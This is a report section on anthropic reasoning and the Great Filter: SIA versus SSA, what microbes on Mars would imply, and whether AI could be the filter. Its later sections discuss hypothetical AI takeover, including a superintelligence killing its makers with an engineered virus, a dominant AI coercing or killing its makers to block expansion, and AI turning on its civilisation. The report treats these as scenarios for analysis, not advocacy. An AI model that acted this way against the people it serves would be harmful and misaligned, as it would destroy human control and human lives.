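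### What our existence says about r and s

Bostrom's view that our existence is no evidence about r and s is like the first row for SSA. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) works out both views for a woman, Alice, who knows only that she exists. In this report's notation, the chance that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere is about N × r × s × ε, where ε is the tiny chance that any given observer would have those memories. If she takes the existence of such a person as her evidence, she favours large values of r and s, as she would on SIA. With log-uniform priors, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that r is above 0.001, even if she has spent her life in a prison cell and never seen the sky.

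Brewer and colleagues think she should also include the chance of being Alice and not one of the other observers. That chance is smaller in a more crowded universe, and the result is

ε × [1 − (1 − rs)^N].

This hardly changes with r and s unless their product is below about 1/N, in which case there would probably be no observers at all. Bostrom's condition that the universe be big enough for somebody to exist likewise requires the product to be at least about 1/N. On this view, the updates calculated in earlier sections stand.

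### Grace's argument

In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* (2010), Katja Grace showed that SIA makes it more likely that the filter is ahead of us. She imagined three equally likely possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and after our stage in the third. In each world, one planet gets past the filter. So one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. SIA weights the worlds by those numbers, which raises the chance that the filter is ahead from a third to three fifths.

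With a realistic number of planets, the shift is very large. The person in the earlier example starts with a 10 per cent credence that the filter is ahead. If there would be a million times more civilisations like ours with the filter ahead than with it behind, the odds go from 1:9 to about 111,000:1, or 99.999 per cent, before anyone has looked for life elsewhere. A million is a cautious figure, because the observable universe could hold up to 10²² civilisations like ours if the only hard step comes after our stage, and might hold only one if it comes before.

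A low starting credence in a large future filter does little to prevent a pessimistic conclusion. Xu considers someone who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to half the filter being ahead of us, and otherwise expects at most one of its 22 orders of magnitude to be ahead. Worlds with half the filter, or 11 orders, ahead have at least 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations at our stage as the others. SIA would therefore raise the one-in-a-billion credence to odds of about ten to one in favour.

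Brian Tomasik objected that we know we live on Earth, and a crowded universe contains no more Earths than an empty one. He withdrew the objection in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* after seeing that it took for granted that Earth is inhabited instead of treating that as evidence. Suppose life arises on one of four planets if the filter is early, and on all four if it is late. The chance that Earth is inhabited is then 25% with an early filter and 100% with a late one, so the fact that people live here favors a late filter.

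A more serious gap is that SIA also favours a universe where life everywhere started late, so that many civilisations have just reached our stage and none has had time to spread. No filter is needed to explain why they haven't spread. But planets like Earth were forming billions of years before ours, so a late start everywhere would need a special cause.

Hanson had used SIA to reject the doomsday argument, but then found that SIA led him to a similar conclusion. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted Grace's reasoning, drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival, and became keener on building refuges.

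Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily avoid a higher estimate of extinction risk. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) examined three principles, of which at most one can be correct, and found that all of them can raise the risk, though SSA gives different results under some assumptions. If the reference class includes our descendants and civilisations like ours usually spread through space, nearly all observers would live after the expansion, so it would be surprising to find ourselves before it. SSA then also favours a filter ahead of us. Someone who accepts SSA can therefore keep the earlier figures only if they exclude such descendants from the reference class or had already allowed for them in the original 10 per cent.

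### Every late risk goes up

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, put Grace's conclusion into a model of civilisations that expand at a constant speed v. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to

γ × e^(−γqv³S),

where γ is the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, q is the share of them that expand, and S is a constant set by the history of the universe. The first γ counts how many arise, and the exponential is the fraction of space that nobody has yet filled. SIA favours a high γ, but this is compatible with empty space only if civilisations rarely expand, or expand slowly.

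If γ could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, SIA divides the prior for q by q. Someone who thought q was equally likely to be a half or one in a thousand would become 99.8 per cent sure of the lower value. Olson and Ord show that this applies separately to each independent obstacle that every civilisation must pass, so a harmless one, such as a lack of interest in travel, can't account for the whole shift. A survey of the sky that finds nobody doesn't change the estimate of q. We would return to the original estimate only once we had started to expand ourselves, which would be too late for it to serve as a warning.

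Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reaches a less gloomy result with a similar model. He considers self-spreading machines that make every galaxy they reach unable to produce new observers. Spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now if only about one galaxy in a million had launched them. On SSA, our existence is weak evidence about whether this has happened, because new observers can evolve only in galaxies the machines haven't reached. On SIA, the best-supported universe is about 63 per cent full, because it has many civilisations but still leaves room for new ones.

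The difference comes from Kipping's assumption that the launch rate is proportional to the rate at which observers arise, which in effect fixes q. Once q can vary, as in Olson and Ord's model, SIA lowers our estimate of it. Kipping's picture is also hard to reconcile with our seeing no sign of the machines if they are slow and alter the galaxies they occupy, since we would see many altered galaxies long before the machines arrived here.

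### What a Martian microbe would add

Finding independent life on Mars would barely change the view of someone who accepts SIA, because they already give the origin of life only about a four-in-a-million chance of being the filter. In the example above, it would raise their credence that the filter is ahead from 99.9991 to 99.9995 per cent. Without SIA, the credence would rise from 10 to 16.7 per cent.

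This is an inference from Grace's argument; Grace doesn't discuss Mars. The nearest published support is a calculation by Brewer and colleagues in which Alice is sure that life is common without observing any planets, but they present that result as a reason to reject this kind of reasoning.

In Verendel and Häggström's model, with the number of planets fixed, SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by r × s because we exist, exactly as finding a civilisation like ours on one other planet would. Anyone who accepts SIA should therefore already be as pessimistic as other people would be after finding such a civilisation. With the log-uniform prior, their expected q is 7 × 10⁻²². In a new calculation, adding a discovery of microbes lowers it to 6 × 10⁻²³, but at either value humanity would have no realistic prospect of spreading through space.

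Finding nothing wouldn't help much either. If 60 suitable planets turned out to be lifeless, someone who accepts SIA would conclude that life probably starts on fewer than one planet in 20, but not that it almost never starts. In the example, this would reduce the late filter's millionfold advantage by a factor of about 60, leaving the credence above 99.9 per cent. On SIA, we could learn a great deal about biology from the searches described in this report, but almost nothing new about our prospects.

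### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is that it lets people settle questions about the physical world by reasoning alone. In Bostrom's example, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two equally plausible ones. The first implies a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

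Grace's argument has the same form, with astronomers in place of physicists. The objection is stronger when the number of observers can be infinite. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001) points out that SIA makes any theory with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than any theory with a finite number. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) accepts the philosopher's reasoning and argues that we probably live in a universe where life spreads between stars, because such a universe has more observers. If so, the origin of life is unlikely to be the filter, and a later step is more likely to be. This seems too easy a way to settle a question that otherwise requires estimates of how many rocks travel between stars and how many carry life.

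Defenders can reply that the philosopher's confidence comes from the same reasoning that gave 99 per cent for tails in the coin toss, applied to larger numbers. If it is reasonable to favour tails when tails creates a hundred times as many people, it is hard to say at what number the reasoning should stop. They can add that SSA has odd consequences too, as the doomsday argument shows. Brewer and colleagues accept those consequences, and say that the last person alive should take being last as some evidence that few people ever lived, although in practice other evidence about the past would outweigh it.

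The dispute is still open. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues from life's existence to the reality of many histories, but acknowledges that its case depends on treating that existence as evidence at all. Kipping writes that there is no definitive theory of this kind of reasoning, which is called anthropic reasoning.

### Simulated observers

Xu, who based his essay on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts SIA for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to Grace's conclusion. Her argument counts only civilisations that evolved on planets. A civilisation that had spread across many galaxies could also run computer simulations of earlier ones, containing people who see what we see. If these simulated people count as observers, they could vastly outnumber people on real planets.

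In Xu's example, an expanding civilisation produces a trillion times as many simulated observers in our position as would exist if civilisations were common but all stalled. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether such simulations are possible, or whether anyone in them would be conscious, make little difference. Someone who put the chance of both at one in a million would still end up with odds of a million to one for expansion.

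The number of simulations is greatest when civilisations expand often enough to use most of the available resources. Beyond that point, SIA doesn't strongly favour any particular rate at which civilisations arise or fail. Xu concludes that on SIA we are probably in a simulation, and that we can't say much about where the filter lies in the world outside it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares several kinds of anthropic reasoning in one detailed model of expanding civilisations. Its author, Tristan Cook, writes in a comment on the forum version that SIA no longer implies doom once he includes simulations.

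This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Grace's argument on the basis of SIA, which implies the simulations too. It isn't very comforting, because it replaces one startling conclusion with another. It would also make a Martian microbe harder to interpret, because a simulated Mars might contain whatever its makers put there. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA and prefer an approach closer to Stuart Armstrong's.

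### Deciding without the probability

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes asking what someone in the coin-toss rooms should do instead of what they should believe. His theory uses the ordinary odds, without adjusting them for the number of observers. It also takes into account that people who reason alike will make the same choice, so each of them is in effect choosing for all. The right choice then depends on whom they care about.

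Suppose a ticket costs 50p and pays £1 if the filter is ahead. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, and who cares only about their own money, should refuse it. Now suppose the buyer cares equally about everyone, and that a million times as many people would face the same choice if the filter were ahead. The expected gain is 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 50p, or £50,000, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 50p, or 45p. This buyer should take the ticket, just as someone who accepted SIA would, but without believing that the filter is probably ahead. Armstrong resolves the case of the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, and an altruistic one can accept extreme odds because so many others would share the winnings.

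Lukas Finnveden applied both SIA and Armstrong's theory to the lack of any sign of alien civilisations in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). The two lead to the same actions for someone who wants the best total outcome. Finnveden estimated that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets were near enough, and formed early enough, for a civilisation from any of them to have reached us by now. None did, so the share of planets that produce an expanding civilisation is almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁵. SIA raises the estimate towards that limit, to a median of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, we would expect about 0.7 civilisations to have reached us, and the chance that none had would be about half.

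This result hardly depends on the prior. Finnveden obtained it even with a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. If Earth's descendants spread through the universe, they would on average find about 95 per cent of the reachable part already occupied. Without them, other civilisations would eventually take nearly two thirds of the rest. We can learn little from these figures about a filter ahead, because Finnveden assumed that at least one civilisation in 10,000 at our stage goes on to send probes to other galaxies.

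Finnveden left out lower values because they should have little effect on what we do. If the filter is ahead, far more civilisations make the same choices as we do, but each controls far less of the future. One civilisation that spreads to 10²² solar systems controls about as much as 10²² civilisations that never leave their own. The two effects roughly cancel, so someone who cares about the total long-term future should act on the ordinary estimate rather than the SIA estimate. It seems to follow that finding a Martian microbe would matter again to such a person, who should act as if the chance of a filter ahead had risen from 10 to 16.7 per cent, whatever they think of SIA.

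### Testing the reasoning

The economist James Miller suggested testing Grace's reasoning on people who had been in a similar position. A prehistoric tribe settles a large island and finds nobody there. Either the island is hard to reach, or disasters keep wiping out the people who settle it. Miller argued that if Grace's reasoning is sound, most groups that settled large, empty islands should have died out.

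Suppose 100 groups reach each accessible island and ten reach each remote one. On safe islands the first group survives, and on dangerous ones each group dies before the next arrives. With ten islands of each kind, this is how many groups find an empty island:

| Island | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hard to reach | 10 | 100 |

Of the 1,120 groups that find nobody, 1,100 are on dangerous islands and will die out. This count wouldn't test SIA, because all the islands exist in the same world, and someone who accepts SSA would also count the groups and reach the same answer. SSA and SIA disagree only about which of several possible worlds is real, and archaeologists can examine just one. The prediction also depends on how many islands were dangerous. If all of them had been safe, settlers who gave each kind equal odds would have wrongly expected a disaster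 because their odds were mistaken.

Olson and Ord propose a test that does separate the two assumptions. Their model divides the prior for expansion speed v by v³, since slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who initially thinks top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed are equally likely should, on SIA, become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. If engineers then showed that the higher speed was practical, this would count against SIA by a factor of about 365, while finding that only the lower speed was possible would support it by a factor of two. Olson and Ord say that discrediting the prediction about speed would also discredit the one about human survival.

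The test may be weaker than that, because astronomers have already looked at many galaxies without seeing an expanding civilisation. More such civilisations would be visible if they expanded slowly, so seeing none makes slow expansion less likely. If the searches so far would have noticed even a tenth of the visible civilisations, Olson and Ord's formula lowers the probability of the slower speed under SIA from 99.9 to 88 per cent. A fast spacecraft would then count against SIA by a factor of only about four.

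## What a filter ahead of us could be, and whether it would be AI

If the filter is ahead of us, civilisations like ours may nearly always die out, they may survive but be unable or unwilling to spread, or they may spread without changing anything we would notice. Finding independent microbes on Mars would raise the probability of all three by the same proportion, so the rise from 10 to 16.7 per cent in the probability of a filter ahead is only partly a rise in the risk of extinction.

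Suppose someone divides the original 10 per cent into 5 points for dying out, 3 for staying home and 2 for spreading unseen. After the discovery these become 8.3, 5 and 3.3, so half of the increase goes to extinction. Someone who found the other two possibilities unbelievable would assign the whole increase to extinction. How bad the news is therefore depends on how strong the arguments against those two possibilities are.

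### Staying home

Bostrom doubted that civilisations could be common yet all stay on their home planets. Most of the matter and energy a civilisation could use lies beyond its own planet. A civilisation that chose to stay home might also change its mind after a hundred or even fifty thousand years, and either delay would be too short to matter.

Hanson thought even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more energy for their computers and to spread out so that no local disaster could destroy everything. Even a slowly growing population would run out of room quickly on these timescales. At only 0.001 per cent a year, it would multiply by 10²², the number of stars in the observable universe, in about five million years.

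The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilisations must either destroy themselves or lose their aggression, which would leave the survivors with little wish to expand. Hanson replied that, after accounting for differences in power, nobody has found a link between aggression in war and the wish to settle new places. He argued that if a crisis did remove that wish, it would return, because groups that expanded would eventually outnumber the others. He pointed out that crabgrass spreads without any purpose. Preventing expansionist groups from becoming the majority would take a government strong enough to control reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

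Haqq-Misra and colleagues list other obstacles. Interstellar travel may be too difficult or too expensive, governments may not last long enough to organise it, moral failings may shorten the life of societies, travellers may suffer genetic decline, and physics may limit how fast anyone can expand. Physical limits are the most likely to apply to every civilisation, because the laws of physics, unlike costs and politics, are the same everywhere.

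A physical obstacle to interstellar travel would have to stop slow machines as well as fast ships. Voyager 1 has already left the solar system, and at its speed it would cover the distance to the nearest star in roughly 75,000 years. Hanson allowed that the space between stars may be much harsher than it looks. In that case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but would be unlikely to reach other stars.

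### Spreading unseen

Small machines could spread through the galaxy without anyone noticing. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that once AI can run and extend an industry in space by itself, expansion takes so few resources that at least one civilisation would do it. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about the energy in the sunlight that crosses a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light years.

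Ivliev contrasts this with a proposal by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who thinks civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that an AI could have other reasons to expand, such as guarding against disaster and preserving knowledge. It would expand quietly, using small probes and modest mining instead of engineering stars.

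Ivliev infers from the absence of such probes that no old civilisation in our part of the galaxy ever reached this level. But no survey could spot a 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt, and we can conclude less from not having seen an expansion if it would be hard to detect.

But keeping every colony quiet would be difficult. Colonists who used more material and energy could build more probes than their restrained neighbours. Ivliev supposes that the civilisation that launched the probes could shut any of them down, but its command would take 50,000 years to cross half the galaxy.

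These arguments make both alternatives to extinction less likely. Attributing half of the filter ahead to them is a guess, but ruling them out would require knowing much more about what civilisations want and what physics allows.

### What could ruin almost every civilisation

According to Bostrom, a technology could act as a filter only if nearly all sufficiently advanced civilisations discover it and its discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. He defines existential disaster as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so a permanent global tyranny would count even if nobody died.

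A collapse that a civilisation can recover from isn't a Great Filter. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilisation there could have collapsed and recovered a thousand times and still reached us long ago.

The conditions must hold almost without exception for a technology to explain the whole filter. Suppose 99.9 per cent of civilisations discover a technology, and it ruins 99.9 per cent of those that do. About one civilisation in 500 still escapes, so the technology accounts for only 2.7 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude.

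Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes fail this test because some civilisations would escape them by luck. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) cites an estimate that all natural causes together have less than a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. At that rate, 93 per cent of civilisations would survive for 1,000 years. Our own survival might bias such estimates, but about half would still last that long if the true rate were ten times as high.

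Nuclear weapons are a more plausible filter, since most industrial civilisations would probably discover how to release nuclear energy. Bailey still thinks they are an unlikely one because they are hard to build and fear of retaliation has restrained the states that have them. That restraint is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to record a war that had killed everyone. A better objection is that, for nuclear war to be the filter, almost every planet where it happened would have to be left with no survivors capable of rebuilding. Hanson adds that the war would probably have to come before people had spread across their planetary system.

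Environmental collapse has a similar difficulty as a filter. Bailey argues that climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Some species might still fail to, but a filter would have to stop nearly all of them.

Engineered pathogens meet the first condition better. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) argues that any species produced by evolution will suffer from inherited diseases and will learn to alter genes to cure them. Its members could use the same knowledge to cause disease.

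Sotos's model has two quantities. E is the number of people who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey),

and half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a rough guide to E, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If each of them had a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 390 years. After 80 times the median, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left, which is more than enough to explain the silence.

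But 80 times the median is about 31,000 years, and the risk would have to stay the same for that whole period. Sotos acknowledges that better defences would reduce E and that each settled planet should count as a separate civilisation. If civilisations typically settled a second planet after 1,000 years, about one in six would survive long enough to do so. Sotos also counts a civilisation as finished once it can no longer communicate between the stars, although it might recover.

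Differences between civilisations weaken the filter further. Sotos writes that letting P vary would only lower the chance of survival. That is true when P varies among the people in one civilisation, but variation between civilisations raises the average chance of survival because the safest ones survive. If one civilisation in a million developed a complete defence, at least one in a million would last, instead of one in 10²⁴.

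A danger that came directly from physics would avoid this problem. If every civilisation's physicists eventually tried an experiment that destroyed their planet, differences in politics or caution would hardly matter. Bostrom lists high-energy physics experiments among the possible dangers, but nobody has evidence that such an experiment exists.

### Garrett's 200 years

AI seems to meet Bostrom's first condition. The forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that industry on a cosmic scale requires enormous computation for design, robotics and planning, and that a civilisation with that much computing power would have strong economic reasons to build human-level AI long before it could spread through space. Bailey chooses AI partly by elimination, arguing that people are adopting it before they understand it and that it is harder to control than nuclear technology. These are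 good reasons to think AI could be dangerous, but they don't show that it ruins nearly every civilisation.

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett makes the best-known case that AI could be such a filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He expects rival groups to put AI into weapons, where its speed could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear war. If a civilisation avoids that, it may build a superintelligent AI, far more capable than its makers, that kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Settling several planets might protect a civilisation, but he expects this to take much longer than building superintelligence. He concludes that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

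He compares this figure with the silence by using the Drake equation. He multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form, about 0.1 a year, by an optimistic 0.1 for the share that go on to produce a technical civilisation. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any time is then

N ≈ 0.01 × L,

where L is their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, and radio searches could easily have missed so few.

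Garrett assumes the lifetime in this calculation, supposing that AI ruins civilisations before they can settle other planets. The silence doesn't confirm that assumption, because much longer lifetimes fit the silence equally well if civilisations rarely arise. If the share were one in a million instead of one in ten, civilisations could last ten million years and the galaxy would still have only about one at a time.

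Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, ask instead how long civilisations could last without making the silence surprising. They assume a million Earth-like planets in the galaxy, each producing one technical civilisation during five billion habitable years. The galaxy then has, on average, no more than one civilisation at a time if civilisations last less than about 5,000 years, which is at least 25 times Garrett's figure. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that 5,000 years is an upper limit and that actual lifetimes could be much shorter.

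Even that limit is uncertain, because they consider anything from 100,000 to ten million Earth-like planets plausible, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit for a million planets would rise to five million years. Microbes on Mars would support the assumption that life begins on most such planets, but they would not show how often life leads to technology.

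A more basic problem with explaining the silence by a short average lifetime is that a few civilisations could still last long enough to spread. Garrett's optimistic figures imply one new civilisation every hundred years, or about 100 million in the galaxy over ten billion years. If just one in a million had survived its encounter with AI and spread, there would have been a hundred expanding civilisations in the Milky Way. The formula doesn't address this because it counts only the civilisations that are transmitting now.

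Garrett has since proposed another explanation, which uses the same arithmetic. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025), he suggests that AI may help civilisations advance so quickly that we can no longer detect them. The time for which we could detect one is

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max/K_min),

where α is its rate of technological growth, and K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels of technology that our instruments can detect. Garrett takes the highest level to be a million times the lowest. If technology doubles every 25 years, the window lasts about 500 years, and if it doubles every five years, about 100. In *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026), he puts it below about 20 years for a civilisation whose growth is driven by superintelligent AI.

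If civilisations are detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years, there would again be only one or two detectable ones in the galaxy. Our failure to find radio signals is therefore consistent both with AI that kills its makers and with AI that helps them move beyond radio. Neither possibility explains why no galaxy looks engineered. Garrett recommends searching for waste heat as well as radio signals.

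### An AI that spreads has passed the filter

Katja Grace and the researcher Gregory Lewis have objected to the idea that an AI takeover could be the Great Filter. If an AI killed or displaced humanity and then used the resources of other stars, Earth would still have produced an expanding civilisation, which is what the filter is supposed to prevent. If such takeovers had happened often elsewhere, we should see the results.

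Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same difficulty in discussing Garrett's paper. Biological civilisations may last only 100 to 200 years, but the machines that replace them should leave traces too. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel, and takes the lack of galaxy-wide engineering as further evidence of a filter. AI could be that filter only if the disaster stopped the machines as well as the civilisations that built them.

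A filter ahead of us would also have to strike early. As *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out, a filter that strikes only after a civilisation has launched self-replicating probes can't explain the silence, because the probes would carry on without the civilisation.

The silence is therefore evidence against an expanding AI takeover, and so is anything that makes a filter ahead more likely. Suppose such a takeover has a 20 per cent chance if the filter is behind us. If the filter is ahead, the chance is practically zero, because almost nothing that starts at our stage ever spreads visibly, whether people or machines are in charge. With a 10 per cent credence in a filter ahead, the overall chance is 0.9 × 20, or 18 per cent. Finding microbes on Mars lowers it to 0.833 × 20, or 16.7 per cent. (It is a coincidence that this equals the new credence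 in a filter ahead.)

The other outcomes in the table also depend on assumptions. Half of the filter ahead is assumed to consist of disasters after which nothing spreads, as in the division above, and the figures for a filter behind us are only illustrative.

| Outcome | If the filter is behind us | If it is ahead | Before the find | After microbes on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and visibly spreads | 20% | 0% | 18% | 16.7% |
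| A disaster after which nothing spreads | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Humanity survives but never visibly spreads | 15% | 50% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Humanity or its chosen successors visibly spread | 60% | 0% | 54% | 50% |

The combined chance of the two kinds of disaster rises only from 27.5 to 29.2 per cent, because the fall in expanding takeovers offsets part of the rise in non-expanding disasters. Whether the total risk from AI rises depends on the share of non-expanding disasters that AI causes. If that share is 44 per cent, the two changes cancel and the total risk from AI stays the same. If it is lower, finding microbes on Mars would slightly lower the total risk from AI.

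A radio signal from another civilisation would have a much larger effect, because it would make a filter ahead of us almost certain. The chance of a takeover that goes on to expand would fall to nearly zero, and the chance of a disaster after which nothing spreads would rise to about 50 per cent.

The absence of visible AI takeovers elsewhere in the universe should not reassure us much about AI. The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if humanity is typical, AI takeovers should have happened in many places, with effects we could see. Since we see none, the post predicts that some limit will stop AI before it grows that far. One commenter asks why the absence shouldn't instead mean that humanity is not typical and has already passed the filter.

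That reply is right. In the table, the silence lowers the chance of an expanding takeover only from 20 to 18 per cent, because the filter is probably behind us. The chance would fall to 2 per cent only for someone who was 90 per cent sure that the filter is ahead. Supporters of SIA are at least that sure, so the argument against an expanding takeover is much stronger for them.

### AI disasters that would leave the sky empty

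Two kinds of AI disaster could still be the filter. In the first, AI helps people destroy themselves, for instance by designing a pathogen or escalating a war before anyone can stop it. In the second, AI destroys its makers and then breaks down or does not spread through space.

The first kind adds to the dangers of nuclear weapons and pathogens without removing the main objection to treating them as the filter. AI could make such weapons easier to build or quicker to use, which would raise E or P in Sotos's model, but it could also improve vaccines, surveillance and other defences. For AI-enabled weapons to be the filter, attack would have to defeat defence on practically every planet and leave no machines capable of carrying on.

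In the second kind, an AI might act against its civilisation before it could run power stations, mines and chip factories without people. This mistake would be fatal to the AI, but one able to defeat a whole civilisation would often foresee it. Sotos suggests that machines could also fail through a software epidemic. Designed systems may be more alike than evolved organisms, so one piece of hostile code might disable them all.

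The period in which an AI could kill its makers but not leave the planet may also be short. Garrett expects superintelligence to arrive well before self-sufficient settlements on other planets, but machines don't need such settlements to leave the planet. Ivliev notes that SpaceX unveiled a design for an orbital data-centre satellite in June 2026, ahead of a planned application for up to a million of them. These ambitions may come to little, but they suggest that AI and space industry could develop together.

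In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) imagines a gentler ending in which populations shrink until nobody is left. The machines that replaced the missing workers then stop, because they were only tools. Dougan thinks machines would have to become conscious to colonise the galaxy. Hanson's crabgrass is a good reply, because it spreads without being conscious. For falling birth rates to be the filter, they would also have to affect every group in every civilisation, since any group that kept growing would eventually replace the rest.

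In other proposals, the AI survives and stays out of sight. The forum post *the dark planet why the fermi paradox survives critique* suggests that a civilisation with advanced AI either hides completely or collapses, and that it might prefer exploring virtual worlds to crossing space. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* suggests that a dominant AI may keep its makers from expanding by killing, persuading or coercing them. It argues that killing them explains the silence only if the AI also limits its own growth, which would be a narrow combination of motives. It presents coercion as more likely, because an AI that thought expansion dangerous or wrong would have a reason to prevent it.

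This is the most interesting of the AI proposals because it answers Hanson's objection that some group will always break away. A single AI with stable goals could enforce a ban on expansion for millions of years, and humanity might survive under it. But it could enforce the ban only within its reach, so AIs built by different species around different stars would still have to adopt the same policy independently. If Garrett's 100 million civilisations had each built an AI, and 99 per cent of those AIs had adopted the ban, a million AIs in this galaxy alone would have been free to expand.

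The author also gives little weight to the possibility that humanity is the first civilisation to get this far, though Sandberg and colleagues' estimates make this quite likely. If we are alone, we don't need AI to explain why we haven't detected other civilisations.

None of these scenarios seems likely to stop nearly every civilisation. AI could still be extremely dangerous without being anything like a Great Filter. If it destroyed nine in ten civilisations at our stage, it would account for just one of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude, and the sky would look much the same as if it destroyed none.

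Direct evidence about AI risk is far more informative than finding microbes on Mars would be. As of late 2026, AI systems can work for long periods with little supervision, and researchers can test whether they respect restrictions, whether monitoring catches violations, and how much they speed up the development of their successors. A single test result that was twice as likely in a world heading for an expanding takeover as in one that wasn't would raise the 18 per cent in the table to about 31 per cent, while microbes on Mars would lower the 18 per cent by 1.3 points.

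## Whether it is bad news, and what it should change

Finding a fossil in a Martian rock would give people reason to think that humanity's future had been less promising all along, much as a blood test can reveal a disease that a patient already had. The discovery would not make that future any worse, because the fossil would have been there for billions of years whether or not anyone found it.

Refusing to look therefore cannot improve our prospects. Cancelling the Mars missions would not even spare us bad news on average, because our expected credence in a filter ahead of us is 10 per cent with or without a probe. When Bostrom hopes the probes find nothing, he is hoping that there is nothing there to find.

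### Dai's two thought experiments

In a 2010 forum post, *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Wei Dai argued that this hope is a mistake. The argument involves Omega, an imaginary being that can predict people's decisions.

In the first thought experiment, Omega will toss a fair coin, either in one minute or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. You will choose the time shortly before the five years are up, and Omega acts now on its prediction of your choice. Today you would want the late toss, which guarantees everyone five more years. Your future self will already have had those years and might prefer the early toss, since still being alive would then mean the coin had landed tails. But if your future self is going to choose the early toss, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of dying in the next minute. Dai concludes that your future self should choose the late toss too.

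In the second, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. If it landed tails, Omega did nothing. If it landed heads, the device destroyed Earth a million years ago if Omega predicted that you wouldn't press the button, and otherwise will destroy Earth just after you press it. Dai thinks you should press the button, even though leaving it alone looks perfectly safe because you are here. If you are the kind of person who presses, Earth was certain to survive the last million years, and otherwise it had only an even chance.

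Dai reasoned that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to call a late filter bad news. People call it bad news because they think about what they themselves will experience, and a late filter makes them more likely to experience a disaster.

The argument is even stronger when we use the numbers needed to explain the silence. If the only hard step is the origin of life, there may be just one civilisation like ours. If the only hard step comes after our stage, there could be 10²² of them. In either case, about one expands. Someone outside both universes who thought lives like ours were worth living should choose the one with more civilisations.

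### What the replies establish

Hanson agreed in the comments that late filters are good from a "God-view", but said that people who already know they have passed all the earlier steps are right to find a late filter discouraging. He wanted information that would help him make choices now, for himself and his descendants, and did not much care what he would have committed to before the universe began.

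Using the coin analogy, another commenter answered that a late toss is better than an early one, but that an early toss we know we have won is better than a late one we could still lose.

Both sides can be right, because they are comparing different things. Let H be the value of human history so far and F the value of a long future. For a fair coin, the expected values are:

| | Early toss | Late toss |
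|---|---|---|
| Before anything has happened | ½H + ½F | H + ½F |
| Once we know that we are here | H + F | H + ½F |

The late toss is better by ½H in the first row, and the early toss is better by ½F in the second. The second row applies to anyone who reads about a Martian fossil, so Bostrom's claim still holds. But Dai's argument shows that news can be bad for the people who receive it without being bad for the universe as a whole.

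Judging news is also different from judging a decision. One commenter imagined someone who gets drunk, buys a lottery ticket and wins. Buying the ticket was a bad decision, but learning of the win is good news. Dai objected that the win is good news only to someone who has stopped caring about the copies of themselves who lost in other branches of reality.

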